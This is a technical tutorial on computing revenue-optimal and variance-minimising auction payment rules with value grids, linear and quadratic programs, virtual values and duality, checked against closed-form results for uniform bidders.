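# Computing optimal auction payment rules numerically: value grids, convex programs and checks against closed-form rules

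## The design problem and the ideas needed to compute it

An auction is a procedure that uses bids to determine who gets the item for sale and how much each bidder pays. The familiar formats are the English auction, in which the price rises, the Dutch auction, in which it falls, and two sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays either her own bid (first-price) or the second-highest bid (second-price). In auction design, which is part of mechanism design, the designer starts from a goal, such as the highest average revenue, and looks for the rules that serve it best, given that bidders will misstate what the item is worth to them whenever that helps them.

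A known formula gives the best rules for a few goals. For many others, no formula is known, but the conditions the rules must satisfy are easy to write down, so a computer can search for the best rules. The designer replaces the infinitely many values a bidder might have with a finite list, writes the conditions as inequalities, and passes the resulting problem to a general-purpose optimisation solver. This requires the exact conditions, a formula that relates payments to the allocation, and some familiarity with the kinds of optimisation problem that solvers handle reliably.

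### A sealed-bid sale

One seller has one item and faces n bidders. Bidder i knows her value v_i, the most she would pay for the item. Nobody else knows it, but everyone knows its distribution F_i, with density f_i. Values are independent across bidders, and learning a rival's value would not change a bidder's own. This is the independent private values model. A bidder who wins with probability a and pays p has utility v_i·a − p, and she is risk-neutral, so she cares only about its average.

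Each bidder submits a sealed report of her value. Bidder i reports v_i, and w denotes the other bidders' reports, so (v_i, w) is a full profile with one value per bidder. The allocation rule A_i(v_i, w) gives the probability that bidder i receives the item. With a single item, these probabilities are nonnegative and sum to at most 1 over the bidders. The payment rule P_i(v_i, w) gives the amount bidder i pays. Together, the two rules form a mechanism.

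When she fills in her report, a bidder knows v_i and can only guess at w. Averaging over w gives her interim allocation x_i(v_i), the chance of winning that goes with the report v_i, and her interim payment z_i(v_i). A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) if no bidder can raise her average utility by reporting some other value r while the others report truthfully:

v_i x_i(v_i) − z_i(v_i) ≥ v_i x_i(r) − z_i(r), for all i, v_i and r.

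Independence matters here because, if values were correlated, a bidder could learn something about w from her own value, and x_i(r) would no longer be her true chance of winning when she reports r.

Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC) drops the averaging, so that truth must be the best report at every single profile:

v_i A_i(v_i, w) − P_i(v_i, w) ≥ v_i A_i(r, w) − P_i(r, w), for all i, v_i, r and w.

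Bidders must also be willing to turn up. Interim individual rationality (interim IR) means that no bidder expects to lose by taking part, and ex post individual rationality (ex post IR) means that no bidder does lose at any profile:

interim IR: v_i x_i(v_i) − z_i(v_i) ≥ 0, for all i and v_i;

ex post IR: v_i A_i(v_i, w) − P_i(v_i, w) ≥ 0, for all i, v_i and w.

Averaging over w turns DSIC into BIC and ex post IR into interim IR, so the profile-by-profile conditions are stronger, sometimes much stronger. Suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0,1], and the one with the higher report wins and pays half of that report. This rule is BIC, as calculated below. But if a bidder has value 1 and her rival reports 0.2, she pays 0.5 by reporting honestly and would pay only 0.15 by reporting 0.3, which still wins. The rule is therefore not DSIC.

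The modeller has to choose a participation constraint that suits the sale. Ex post IR implies that losers pay nothing. Bojko, McAfee and colleagues argue in *Revenue Variance Minimization* that this is often unrealistic. They give the example of a company bidding for an offshore oil tract, which has to spend money estimating how much oil is there and what it would cost to bring ashore, and does not get that money back if it loses.

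All these conditions concern truthful reports, which are rare in real auctions. Considering only truthful reports loses no generality, because any auction with an equilibrium has a truthful equivalent, in which the seller asks bidders for their values and then places the bids they would have chosen. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) states this result, the revelation principle, as a lemma.

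### The payment identity

BIC looks like a joint condition on x and z. In fact it fixes z almost completely once x is given. Drop the subscript i, take two values s < t, and write the BIC inequality twice, first for a bidder with value t who considers reporting s, then the other way round:

t x(t) − z(t) ≥ t x(s) − z(s)

s x(s) − z(s) ≥ s x(t) − z(t)

Solving each for the difference in payments gives a lower and an upper bound:

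s [x(t) − x(s)] ≤ z(t) − z(s) ≤ t [x(t) − x(s)].

Because s < t, both bounds can hold only if x(t) ≥ x(s). A higher value never lowers the chance of winning.

Now cut the interval from 0 to v into steps of width h and add up the bounds over all the steps. On each step the upper bound exceeds the lower one by h times the rise in x, and x rises by at most 1 in total, so the two sums differ by no more than h. As h shrinks they close in on one number, the integral of u dx(u). Integration by parts then gives the payment identity:

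z(v) = v x(v) − ∫₀^v x(u) du + z(0).

On a finite grid the steps between values do not shrink to zero, so the payments can still vary somewhat. *Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter (Hartline, 2013), draws v x(v) as a rectangle. The bidder keeps the part under the curve x as her utility, and the seller collects the rest.

The converse holds too. If x never decreases and z follows the identity, a bidder with value v who reports r instead gives up

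∫_r^v [x(u) − x(r)] du,

which is never negative, whether r lies above or below v. So BIC amounts to a monotone x plus the identity. Participation becomes simple as well. Utility at value v is the area under x minus z(0), hence interim IR holds for every value as soon as it holds for value 0, that is, when z(0) ≤ 0. A seller who wants revenue and has no reason to subsidise the lowest type sets z(0) = 0, and the formulas below do the same.

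Expected revenue is the sum over bidders of the average of z_i(v_i), so two mechanisms with the same allocation rule and the same payments from the lowest types raise the same expected revenue. This is the revenue equivalence theorem. Hartline notes that the argument does not assume a single round of bidding or that only the winner pays.

The same argument with w held fixed gives the DSIC version of the identity, in which the allocation rule determines P_i(v_i, w) at every profile, apart from the lowest type's payment. When the allocation involves no lottery, the winner pays the lowest value with which she would still have won. Under BIC the identity determines only the average of P_i(v_i, w) over w, so the designer can change payments at individual profiles as long as that average stays the same.

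### One mean, three variances

If two bidders have values uniform on [0,1] and the higher value wins, a bidder with value v wins with probability x(v) = v. The identity then gives an expected payment of z(v) = v² − v²/2 = v²/2. Averaged over v, this is 1/6 for each bidder, so any BIC payment rule for this allocation with z(0) = 0 raises 1/3 on average.

Three standard auctions implement this allocation, and the identity yields their equilibrium bids:

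- In the second-price auction a bidder does best to bid her value. She wins with probability v and then pays her rival's value, which averages v/2 given that it lies below v. The product is v²/2, as it should be.
- In the first-price auction she pays her bid b(v) only when she wins, so v·b(v) = v²/2 and b(v) = v/2. A direct check agrees: against a rival who bids half her value, a bid of b wins with probability 2b and earns (v − b)·2b on average, which peaks at b = v/2. This is also the half-price rule from the example above, which is therefore BIC.
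- In the all-pay auction both bidders pay their bids, win or lose, so b(v) = v²/2 at once. The loser ends up below zero, which violates ex post IR, although interim utility is v² − v²/2 = v²/2 and interim IR holds comfortably.

The seller's revenue R has variance E[R²] − E[R]². The second term is 1/9 in all three auctions, so we only need to compute E[R²].

Second-price revenue R is the smaller of the two values, which has density 2(1 − r), so E[R²] = ∫₀¹ 2r²(1 − r) dr = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The variance is 1/6 − 1/9 = 1/18.

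First-price revenue is half the larger value m, which has density 2m. The mean of m² is ∫₀¹ 2m³ dm = 1/2, so the mean of squared revenue is 1/8. Mean revenue is 1/3, so the variance is 1/8 − 1/9 = 1/72.

All-pay revenue is (v_1² + v_2²)/2. Its square is (v_1⁴ + v_2⁴ + 2 v_1² v_2²)/4, which has average (1/5 + 1/5 + 2/9)/4 = 7/45. The mean revenue is 1/3, so the variance is 7/45 − 1/9 = 2/45.

The ordering may be surprising, since each bidder's all-pay payment depends only on her own value and so looks the steadiest. Splitting E[R²] into the two bidders' squared payments and the cross term explains the ordering.

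| Auction | E[P_1²] + E[P_2²] | 2 E[P_1 P_2] | E[R²] | Variance of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 |
| First-price | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/72 ≈ 0.014 |
| All-pay | 1/10 | 1/18 | 7/45 | 2/45 ≈ 0.044 |

The all-pay auction has the smallest value in the first column, but both bidders can pay a lot at once. When only the winner pays, one payment is always zero, so the cross term vanishes. In the first-price auction, the seller's revenue averages 0.33 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, half that of the second-price auction. Bojko and colleagues prove that no rule with nonnegative payments improves on it here.

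### Where the formulas run out

For average revenue with risk-neutral bidders the identity leads all the way to the optimal auction. Insert z into the expected payment, swap the order of integration, and the payment disappears from the problem:

E[z(v)] = E[φ(v) x(v)], where φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

φ(v) is the virtual value. The seller should give the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keep it if all virtual values are negative. If φ increases with v, this allocation is monotone and therefore BIC with the right payments. For uniform values, φ(v) = 2v − 1, which is positive above 1/2, so the optimal auction for two such bidders is a second-price auction with a reserve price (a minimum price) of 1/2. Hartline (2013), in *Optimal Mechanisms*, computes its revenue by cases. With probability 1/4 both values are below 1/2 and the seller gets nothing. With probability 1/2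 only one is above 1/2 and that bidder pays 1/2. With probability 1/4 both are above 1/2 and the average price is 2/3. The expected revenue is therefore 5/12, compared with 1/3 without the reserve.

The derivation concerns only mean revenue, so it cannot guide a seller who also cares about the spread. In *Auction Form Preferences of Risk-Averse Bid Takers* (Waehrer, Harstad and Rothkopf, 1998), for example, all risk-averse sellers prefer a first-price auction with a suitable reserve to any other standard auction. The derivation also fails when utility is not linear in money. *Simple vs Optimal Mechanisms in Auctions with Convex Payments* (Greenwald, Oyakawa and Syrgkanis, 2017) gives bidders the utility v·x − c(p), where the payment cost c grows more than proportionally with the payment p. The identity then fixes the average of c(p), but the seller collects p. Formulas are also rare when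 there are several items. *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* (Okada and Mikami, 2026) presents the first closed-form optimum for several bidders and several items with independent, identically distributed continuous values, where a bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the items in it.

Greenwald and colleagues describe the optimal mechanism in their setting as the outcome of "an ugly convex program". Because the program is convex, a solver can handle it despite its ugliness.

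### Convex programs and multipliers

An optimisation problem consists of unknown numbers, an objective to minimise or maximise, and constraints. In auction design the unknowns are the allocation probabilities and payments at every profile. The incentive and participation constraints above are linear in these unknowns, because an average over w is a weighted sum with known weights. The type of program depends mostly on the objective.

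A linear program has a linear objective and linear constraints. Maximising expected revenue from risk-neutral bidders is a linear program. A quadratic program keeps the linear constraints but minimises a convex quadratic function. Finding the payment rule with the least variance for a fixed allocation is a quadratic program. E[R] is constant in this case, so minimising the variance means minimising E[R²], a weighted sum of squared total payments.

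In a second-order-cone program the objective is linear again, but a constraint may require the Euclidean length of a vector of linear expressions to stay below another linear expression. This class is wider than it sounds, and it contains the linear and the quadratic programs. Take the payment cost c(p) = p². If the designer treats the felt cost c as the unknown in the incentive constraints, those constraints stay linear, and the remaining link p² ≤ c is the same condition as

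‖(2p, c − 1)‖ ≤ c + 1,

as squaring both sides confirms.

All three types are convex. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and a set is convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points. A convex program minimises a convex function over a convex set. Maximising a linear function over a convex set is also a convex program, because it is equivalent to minimising the function's negative, which is linear and therefore convex.

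In a convex program, every local optimum is also a global one. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* proves this by contradiction in a few lines. Suppose a solver stops at a point a that is at least as good as all its near neighbours, but some distant feasible point b has a lower objective. By convexity, every point on the segment from a to b is feasible, and the objective there is at most a weighted average of its values at a and b. Every point on the segment other than a therefore has a lower objective than a, including points arbitrarily close to a, which contradicts the assumption. Without convexity, a local optimum may not be global, even with one unknown. The function x³ − 3x has a local minimum at x = 1, where a method that only checks nearby points would stop, although the function falls without limit as x decreases.

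Along with the optimum, solvers return a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how fast the optimal objective value changes as the constraint loosens. For example, a seller faces one buyer, whose value is 2 or 3 with equal probability. She does best by charging 2 and always selling, which earns 2, since a price of 3 would earn 1.5 on average. Two constraints limit her revenue: the buyer with value 2 must not lose by taking part, and the buyer with value 3 must not gain by reporting 2.

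Loosening the first constraint by a small amount ε lets the buyer with value 2 lose up to ε. Both payments can then rise by ε, which raises revenue by ε, so the multiplier is 1. Loosening the second by ε lets only the buyer with value 3 be charged ε more. The buyer has value 3 half the time, so revenue rises by ε/2 and the multiplier is 1/2. The constraint that the buyer with value 3 must not lose by taking part has multiplier 0, because she already keeps a surplus of 1 and loosening the constraint does not change revenue.

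The multiplier gives the rate at which the optimum changes when a constraint is changed slightly. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that loosening the constraint by any amount ε improves the optimum by at most ε times the multiplier. In the example, revenue rises at the rate of 1/2 until ε = 1. At that point the buyer with value 3 pays her full value, revenue is 2.5, and her participation constraint, which was slack until then, prevents any further gain.

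## Replacing a continuous value distribution by a grid

The programs described above have unknowns for every profile, and continuous values give infinitely many profiles. To get a finite problem, the designer divides the range of values into m cells and uses a single grid value v_k to represent all values in cell k. The grid value is assigned the cell's total probability f_k, and F_k = f_1 + ... + f_k is the probability of a value no higher than v_k. On a ten-value grid, three bidders have 1,000 profiles and six have a million, so solvers can often handle only a coarse grid.

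Some auctions already restrict bids to a grid. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2024), in *Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design*, point out that people usually bid in whole cents. Nearly all online auctions allow bids only at preset levels, and David, Rogers and colleagues (2007), in *Optimal design of english auctions with discrete bid levels*, study how a seller should choose the number and position of those levels. Below, the true values are continuous and the grid only approximates them, so its errors matter.

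### Cells, grid values and the tail

The designer can give all cells the same width or the same probability. The two choices coincide for uniform values but differ a lot for skewed distributions. Suppose values are exponentially distributed with mean 1, so that a value exceeds v with probability e^(−v). Ten cells of width 0.5 put 39% of the probability in the first cell and less than half a percent in the tenth. Ten cells of equal probability are narrow at the bottom (the first ends at 0.11), but the top one contains every value above 2.30. Bidders in that cell have an average value of 3.30 and account for a third of the overall average value.

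Equal probabilities give fewer ties than equal steps. Two bidders land in the same cell with probability f_1² + ... + f_m², which is smallest, at 1/m, when all the f_k are equal. In the exponential example this is 10%, against 24% with equal steps. But high-value bidders pay the most, and one wide cell at the top makes their payments less accurate. For problems about revenue or its variance, equal steps are probably the safer start.

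The position of each grid value within its cell affects the computed revenue. Suppose a seller faces one buyer whose value is uniform on [0,1]. The best price is 1/2, which earns 0.25 in expectation. If the interval is divided into ten equal cells and each grid value is placed at the upper end of its cell, the grid is 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0. A price of 0.5 then sells at six of the ten grid values and earns 0.30. With grid values at the lower ends, 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9, the same price sells at five of them and earns 0.25, as in the continuous case. With midpoints, the best price is 0.55, which earns 0.275.

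The lower ends do well because a buyer whose value is rounded down accepts a price on the grid exactly when the real buyer would, so the grid gives the true revenue from any such price. Rounding up adds buyers who would have refused. However, lower ends understate the average value, by half a step in the uniform case, whereas a grid value at the mean of its cell keeps the average exact.

Greenwald, Oyakawa and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Optimal Auctions with Convex Perceived Payments*, ran some of their experiments on the grid 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 with probability 0.2 each. This grid includes both ends of the interval, and the optimal revenue from one risk-neutral buyer is also 0.30. The grid is fine for comparing algorithms with each other, as they did, but its revenue figures are a poor guide to revenue under uniform values on [0,1].

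An unbounded distribution also needs a cutoff. *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design* (2018) sets every value above 1/ε to zero and rounds the rest to multiples of ε². If ε is small enough, the discarded values account for an arbitrarily small share of a mechanism's revenue. Rounding up and rounding down then give two finite distributions. After small corrections, their optimal revenues bracket the optimal revenue for the original distribution.

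The right cutoff depends on the objective. For the exponential distribution, values above 5 have only 0.7% of the probability, but they contribute 4% of the average value and 12% of the average squared value. A cutoff that is harmless when the designer maximises revenue may therefore be too low when she minimises variance.

### Breaking ties

With continuous values two bidders almost never have the same value. On a grid they often do, and the allocation rule has to say who wins. If the seller tosses a coin, two bidders with m equally likely values each win with probability

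x_k = (k − 1)/m + 1/(2m)

when their value is v_k. The first term counts the lower values of the rival and the second is half the chance of a tie. For uniform values on [0,1] with grid values at cell midpoints, v_k = (2k − 1)/(2m) as well, so x_k = v_k, just as in the continuous problem.

Another option is to break ties in a fixed order, for instance by letting bidder 1 win all of them. She then wins with probability k/m and her rival with probability (k − 1)/m. This needs no lottery, so it is useful when the seller wants a deterministic auction. However, two bidders who are identical in the model now have different interim allocations, and neither matches the continuous one, so coin tosses are better suited to comparisons with a symmetric formula.

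### Neighbouring constraints and the payment band

On a grid, BIC is a finite list of inequalities, one for each true value and each false report. That makes m(m − 1) per bidder, or 9,900 when m = 100. Most of them are redundant. Keep only those in which a bidder considers the grid value just below or just above her own. They give the same two bounds that led to the payment identity, now with neighbouring grid values in place of s and t, and so confine the rise in the payment to a band:

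v_(k−1)(x_k − x_(k−1)) ≤ z_k − z_(k−1) ≤ v_k(x_k − x_(k−1)).

As before, the interim allocation must be monotone. Now let a bidder with value v_k consider a report two steps down. Adding the upper bounds for both steps gives

z_k − z_(k−2) ≤ v_k(x_k − x_(k−1)) + v_(k−1)(x_(k−1) − x_(k−2)) ≤ v_k(x_k − x_(k−2)),

where the last inequality holds because v_(k−1) < v_k and x does not fall. This is the constraint against the two-step lie. The same addition covers longer jumps and, with the lower bounds, upward lies. Hence 2(m − 1) constraints per bidder suffice, 198 when m = 100. Participation needs only one more, for the lowest value, since each higher type can copy the type below and value the result at least as much.

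Malakhov and Vohra (2004) prove this for identical bidders in *Single and Multi-Dimensional Optimal Auctions*. Giannakopoulos and Hahn extend it to bidders with different distributions and to DSIC, where the neighbouring constraints apply separately for each w. The argument relies on values being single numbers, and so does extending a rule from the grid to the values between grid points. Lundy and Fu (2020) show in *Limitations of Incentive Compatibility on Discrete Type Spaces* that a DSIC rule for a grid of multi-dimensional values may have no DSIC extension.

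Malakhov and Vohra treat the constraints as a network. Each grid value is a node, and node 0 stands for staying out, which means winning and paying nothing. The edge from node j to node k has length v_k(x_k − x_j), the most by which type k's payment z_k may exceed z_j. The largest payment the seller can ask of type k is the length of the shortest path from node 0 to node k. In their example, two bidders have value 1 or 2 with equal probability and a coin toss settles ties, so the winning probabilities are x_1 = 1/4 and x_2 = 3/4. The direct path to the node for value 2 has length 3/2. The path through the node for value 1 is shorter, with length 1/4 + 1 = 5/4, so the largest payments are 1/4 and 5/4. Each bidder pays 3/4 on average.

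But these are only the largest payments. The lower end of the band allows z_2 to be anything from 3/4 to 5/4. At the lower end each bidder pays only 1/2 on average, although the allocation and the lowest type's payment are the same.

So revenue equivalence, which is exact for continuous values, holds only approximately on a grid. *Tropical Geometry and Mechanism Design* (2016) gives the general condition: payments are unique, up to a constant, exactly when their upper and lower bounds coincide. Malakhov and Vohra do state a revenue equivalence theorem for grids, but their proof sets every payment equal to the length of the shortest path, so it covers only the top of the band. A solver that maximises revenue ends up there anyway, because raising z_k to the top of the band never breaks a constraint that matters. Starting from z_1 = v_1 x_1 and taking the top at every step gives the payments

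z_k = v_k x_k − [(v_2 − v_1)x_1 + (v_3 − v_2)x_2 + ... + (v_k − v_(k−1))x_(k−1)],

a sum in place of the integral in the continuous payment identity.

### Two uniform bidders at several grid sizes

To see how much the band matters, suppose two bidders have uniform values on [0,1], divided into m equal cells with grid values at the midpoints. The auction gives the item to the bidder with the higher value and breaks ties with a coin toss. Then x_k = v_k, and expected revenue in the continuous case is 1/3.

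In the middle of the band, each step raises the payment by the average of v_(k−1) and v_k, times 1/m. Since 1/m is also the distance between the two values, the step equals (v_k² − v_(k−1)²)/2. If the lowest type pays v_1²/2, the steps add up to z_k = v_k²/2, which is the continuous payment at every grid value. The only remaining error comes from averaging v² over the grid instead of the interval. Expected revenue is

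1/3 − 1/(12m²),

or 0.3325 for m = 10. The shortfall 1/(12m²) is the variance of a uniform value within one cell, which the grid leaves out.

At the top of the band, with the lowest type paying v_1², the payment formula above gives z_k = v_k²/2 + v_k/(2m) − 1/(8m²). Expected revenue is

1/3 + 1/(2m) − 1/(3m²),

which is 0.38 for m = 10, or 14% too high. The table adds the bottom of the band, with the lowest type paying v_1²/2 as in the middle case.

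| Grid values m | Bottom of band | Middle of band | Top of band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.330 | 0.420 |
| 10 | 0.288 | 0.333 | 0.380 |
| 20 | 0.309 | 0.333 | 0.358 |
| 100 | 0.328 | 0.333 | 0.338 |

A second-price auction on the ten-value grid raises 0.335 on average. The top of the band is higher because it corresponds to a rule in which the winner pays half a step more than the loser's value. Suppose the rival has value 0.45 and the bidder has 0.55. She pays 0.50 and gains 0.05. If she reported 0.45 instead, she would tie and win half the time at a price of 0.45, which also gives her 0.05 on average, so she has no reason to lie. A bidder with a value of 0.48 would have a reason to lie, but the grid contains no such bidder. With continuous values such bidders exist, and the surcharge no longer works.

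Greenwald and colleagues state that the top-of-band formula, with c(p) in place of the payment, is necessary and sufficient for incentive compatibility and participation on a grid. It is sufficient but not necessary, since the second-price auction with coin tosses meets both requirements and charges less. This does not affect their optimal auctions, because a seller who maximises revenue takes the largest payments she can get. A designer who minimises variance, however, has to fix the z_k first, because a solver free to choose any point in the band could reduce variance by lowering average revenue. For comparisons with a continuous formula, the natural choice is the continuous payment at each grid value.

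### Grid virtual values

For the top-of-band payments, expected revenue again depends only on the allocation. To see this, multiply z_k by f_k and add over k. The term (v_(k+1) − v_k)x_k appears with a minus sign in the payment of every type above k, and those types have total probability 1 − F_k. Collecting everything that multiplies x_k gives

E[z] = f_1 φ_1 x_1 + ... + f_m φ_m x_m, where φ_k = v_k − (v_(k+1) − v_k)(1 − F_k)/f_k.

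The number φ_k is the grid virtual value. At the top of the grid 1 − F_m = 0, so φ_m = v_m. The product f_k φ_k is the change in expected revenue from a single buyer when the seller lowers her price from v_(k+1) to v_k. She gains v_k if the buyer's value is exactly v_k and loses the price difference if it is higher. As the grid steps shrink, φ_k approaches the continuous virtual value.

For the one-buyer grids, the formula's result depends on where the grid values lie in their intervals. On the upper ends 0.1, ..., 1.0, it gives 2v − 1, the same function as in the continuous case. On the midpoints it gives 2v − 0.95, and on the lower ends 2v − 0.9. The upper-end grid has the worst revenue figure even though its function is exact, because rounding up moves buyers to values at which the function is larger.

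With two bidders and ten midpoints, the best auction sells only at grid values of 0.55 and above, where the virtual value 2v − 0.95 is positive. The revenue program should return the winner's average virtual value, 0.4525, which is the optimal revenue on this grid. The continuous optimum is lower, at 5/12 or about 0.417, but the difference comes from the grid and not from a better auction.

Giving the item to the buyer with the highest virtual value works only if φ_k never falls as k rises. Suppose a single buyer has value 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The virtual values are 1, −1 and 4. If the seller sells whenever the virtual value is positive, the buyer gets the item at value 2 but not at value 3, so a buyer with value 3 would report 2.

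Ironing fixes this by replacing the virtual values in the stretch where they decrease with their probability-weighted average, here (0.5·1 − 0.1·1)/0.6 = 2/3. The ironed values 2/3, 2/3 and 4 are all positive, so the seller should always sell, at a price of 2. The expected revenue is then 2, compared with 1.5 at a price of 3 and 1.6 at a price of 4.

After ironing, values 2 and 3 count as equal, which creates ties between bidders with different values. The seller must break these ties the same way whether a bidder's value is 2 or 3. If bidder 1 won such a tie when her value was 2 and lost it when her value was 3, her chance of winning would fall as her value rose, and no payments could make truthful reporting optimal for her.

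A carelessly chosen grid can create dips in the virtual values that the continuous distribution does not have. For example, [0,1] can be cut into cells whose widths alternate between 0.1 and 0.3, with the grid values at the midpoints. For uniform values, the true virtual value 2v − 1 always rises, but the virtual value computed on this grid falls from −0.15 at v = 0.25 to −0.55 at v = 0.45. This happens because the formula uses the distance between neighbouring midpoints, which is always 0.2 in this part of the grid, while the probabilities alternate between 0.1 and 0.3. If the grid values are instead the lower ends of the cells, the distance to the next grid value equals the cell's width, and the virtual values for a uniform distribution rise however uneven the cells are. If a solver returns an allocation with flat stretches that the theory does not predict, the grid may be the cause.

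### What linear-programming duality proves

For a given allocation, payments at the top of the band are the best. Giannakopoulos and Hahn derive this, and the rest of the theory of optimal auctions on a grid, from a linear program. The program maximises expected revenue over all allocation and payment rules for one item, subject to the neighbouring DSIC constraints, monotonicity, and the limit of one item per profile. Every such program has a dual program, whose unknowns are the multipliers on the constraints and whose optimal value is the same.

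Payments can take any sign in their program, so each one produces an equation among the multipliers in the dual. Write λ_k for the multiplier on the constraint that type k must not gain by reporting the value below (for k = 1, by staying out), and μ_k for the one that type k must not gain by reporting the value above. Suppressing the other bidders' values, the equations say

λ_k + μ_k − λ_(k+1) − μ_(k−1) = f_k.

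Adding them from k up to m makes most terms cancel and leaves

λ_k = μ_(k−1) + f_k + f_(k+1) + ... + f_m.

All multipliers are nonnegative and the probabilities are positive, so λ_k is positive. In a linear program, a constraint with a positive multiplier holds with equality at every optimum. Each type is therefore indifferent between reporting truthfully and making the report just below, so every revenue-maximising auction is at the top of the band. When the upward multipliers μ are zero, λ_k is the probability that the value is at least v_k. In the earlier example, where the buyer's value is 2 or 3, these probabilities are 1 and 1/2, which match the two multipliers computed there.

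Substituting these multipliers into the remaining dual constraints makes the virtual values appear as coefficients of the allocation. Giannakopoulos and Hahn then take the dual again, which gives a smaller problem with the same optimal auctions. This problem maximises the average virtual value of the winner over monotone allocations, and the payments follow from the top-of-band formula. The multipliers on the monotonicity constraints iron the virtual values. They are zero where virtual values rise, and where virtual values dip they are exactly large enough to flatten the dip.

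For any finite grid, even if bidders have different distributions, there is always an optimal auction without lotteries. This is because the constraints on the allocation are totally unimodular, so the corners of the feasible set consist of zeros and ones, and a linear program always has an optimum at a corner. One such auction gives the item to the bidder with the highest nonnegative ironed virtual value and charges her the lowest grid value with which she would still have won. Any fixed order of the bidders can settle ties. Splitting the item among tied bidders, or tossing a coin, raises the same revenue but makes the auction random.

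Any optimal DSIC auction is also optimal among BIC auctions, even though BIC is the weaker requirement. Giannakopoulos and Hahn repeat their argument with the BIC constraints, which average over the other bidders' values, and obtain the same virtual values. The amounts needed for ironing are unique, and they differ between the two programs only by a factor, the probability of the other bidders' values w. An optimal DSIC auction therefore comes with a full set of multipliers for the BIC program, which proves that no BIC auction earns more. The converse is false, because many payment rules with the same interim payments are BIC but not DSIC.

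Elkind's *Designing And Learning Optimal Finite Support Auctions* had already adapted Myerson's auction to finite distributions and shown how to construct it in time polynomial in the number of bidders and grid values. According to Giannakopoulos and Hahn, that work proved the auction optimal only among DSIC mechanisms. They regard their general statement of the equivalence as new, and they extend it to other convex limits on who can be served and to sellers who weigh revenue against the bidders' total value. The equivalence depends on linear utility. Greenwald and colleagues give an example with a strictly convex payment cost c(p) in which the best BIC auction earns strictly more than the best DSIC auction.

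## Finding the payment rule with the least revenue variance

For a fixed allocation rule, many BIC payment rules have the same interim payments and so the same average revenue. They differ in how much the seller's revenue varies across profiles, and a quadratic program finds the one with the least variance. The program below imposes ex post IR and does not allow the seller to pay bidders.

### The program

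The designer starts with an allocation rule A and one interim payment z_i(v_i) for each bidder and grid value. As before, she takes these numbers from the continuous payment identity. Let f(v) be the probability of the profile v and R(v) = P_1(v) + ... + P_n(v) the revenue there. Since the interim payments fix E[R], it is enough to minimise the second moment E[R²]. The program is

minimise Σ_v f(v) [P_1(v) + ... + P_n(v)]²

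subject to Σ_w f(w) P_i(v_i, w) = z_i(v_i), for all i and v_i,

0 ≤ P_i(v) ≤ v_i A_i(v), for all i and v.

The unknowns are the payments P_i(v), with n payments for each of the m^n profiles. Two bidders and ten grid values give 200 unknowns and 20 equalities. The program needs no incentive constraints, because whether a bidder gains by lying depends only on x and z. Instead, the designer checks once, before solving, that z lies in the payment band. The bounds make losers pay nothing, since A_i(v) = 0 for them.

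If a coin toss settles a tie, P_i(v) is bidder i's average payment over the toss, and bidder i pays P_i(v)/A_i(v) after winning it. Revenue may then depend on the toss, and the program misses that part of the variance. Listing the two results of the toss as separate profiles includes it. If the bidders are identical and pay the same amount at a tie, revenue does not depend on the toss.

The program has a solution exactly when 0 ≤ z_i(v_i) ≤ v_i x_i(v_i) for every bidder and grid value. Averaging the bounds over w shows that the condition is necessary. It is also sufficient, because the payments

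P_i(v) = A_i(v) z_i(v_i)/x_i(v_i)

then satisfy every constraint (where x_i is zero, z_i must be zero too, and bidder i pays nothing). This is the winner-pays-bid rule, in which a winner pays the bid b_i(v_i) = z_i(v_i)/x_i(v_i). So any nonnegative interim payments that satisfy interim IR are compatible with ex post IR as well.

The condition can fail for a trivial reason. If bidder 1 wins all ties on the ten-value uniform grid with two bidders, bidder 2 never wins with her lowest value, 0.05, but the continuous identity still assigns her an interim payment of 0.05²/2 = 0.00125. The program is then infeasible, although nothing is wrong with the auction. Breaking ties with a coin toss, or setting that one payment to zero, makes the program feasible.

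### Conditions for an optimum

Suppose bidder i pays a little less at profile (v_i, w) and a little more at (v_i, w′), in amounts that leave z_i(v_i) unchanged. Average squared revenue falls if R was higher at the first profile than at the second. Each bidder should therefore pay at the profiles where revenue is otherwise low, and at the optimum no such shift helps. For each bidder and value there is then a number λ_i(v_i) with

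2R(v) = λ_i(v_i) wherever 0 < P_i(v) < v_i A_i(v),

2R(v) ≥ λ_i(v_i) wherever a winner i pays 0,

2R(v) ≤ λ_i(v_i) wherever a winner i pays her full value.

Losers' payments are fixed, so no condition applies to them. With the constraints as written above, the solver's multiplier on the equality for z_i(v_i) is f_i(v_i) λ_i(v_i), up to a sign convention, so it has to be divided by the probability f_i(v_i) before values can be compared.

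Half of λ_i(v_i) is a revenue target for bidder i. Given what the others pay, she pays whatever brings revenue to that target, but never less than zero or more than her value.

These conditions are also sufficient. Let P′ be another feasible rule with revenue R′. Squaring is convex, so R′² ≥ R² + 2R(R′ − R), and it is enough to show that 2R(R′ − R) is not negative on average. This average is the sum over bidders of the averages of 2R(P′_i − P_i). Replacing 2R by 2R − λ_i(v_i) leaves each of these averages unchanged, because λ_i depends only on v_i and both rules have the same interim payments. Each product (2R − λ_i)(P′_i − P_i) is at least zero, because bidder i pays nothing under P where 2R exceeds λ_i, and pays as much as she can where 2R is below λ_i. *Winner-Pays-Bid Auctions Minimize Variance* (McAfee, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper by Bojko and colleagues,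 uses the same split to find optimal rules under interim IR.

The argument works for any smooth convex function g in place of the square. The derivative g′ never decreases, so R ≥ λ_i/2 implies g′(R) ≥ g′(λ_i/2), and the same holds with ≤ or = in place of ≥. The payment rule that minimises variance therefore also minimises the average of g(R) for every such g. For example, a designer who wants to penalise only low revenue can still solve the quadratic program.

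All optimal rules give the same revenue at each profile. If two optimal rules had revenues R and R′ that differed at some profile, the rule halfway between them would be feasible, and the second moment of its revenue would be lower by a quarter of E[(R − R′)²].

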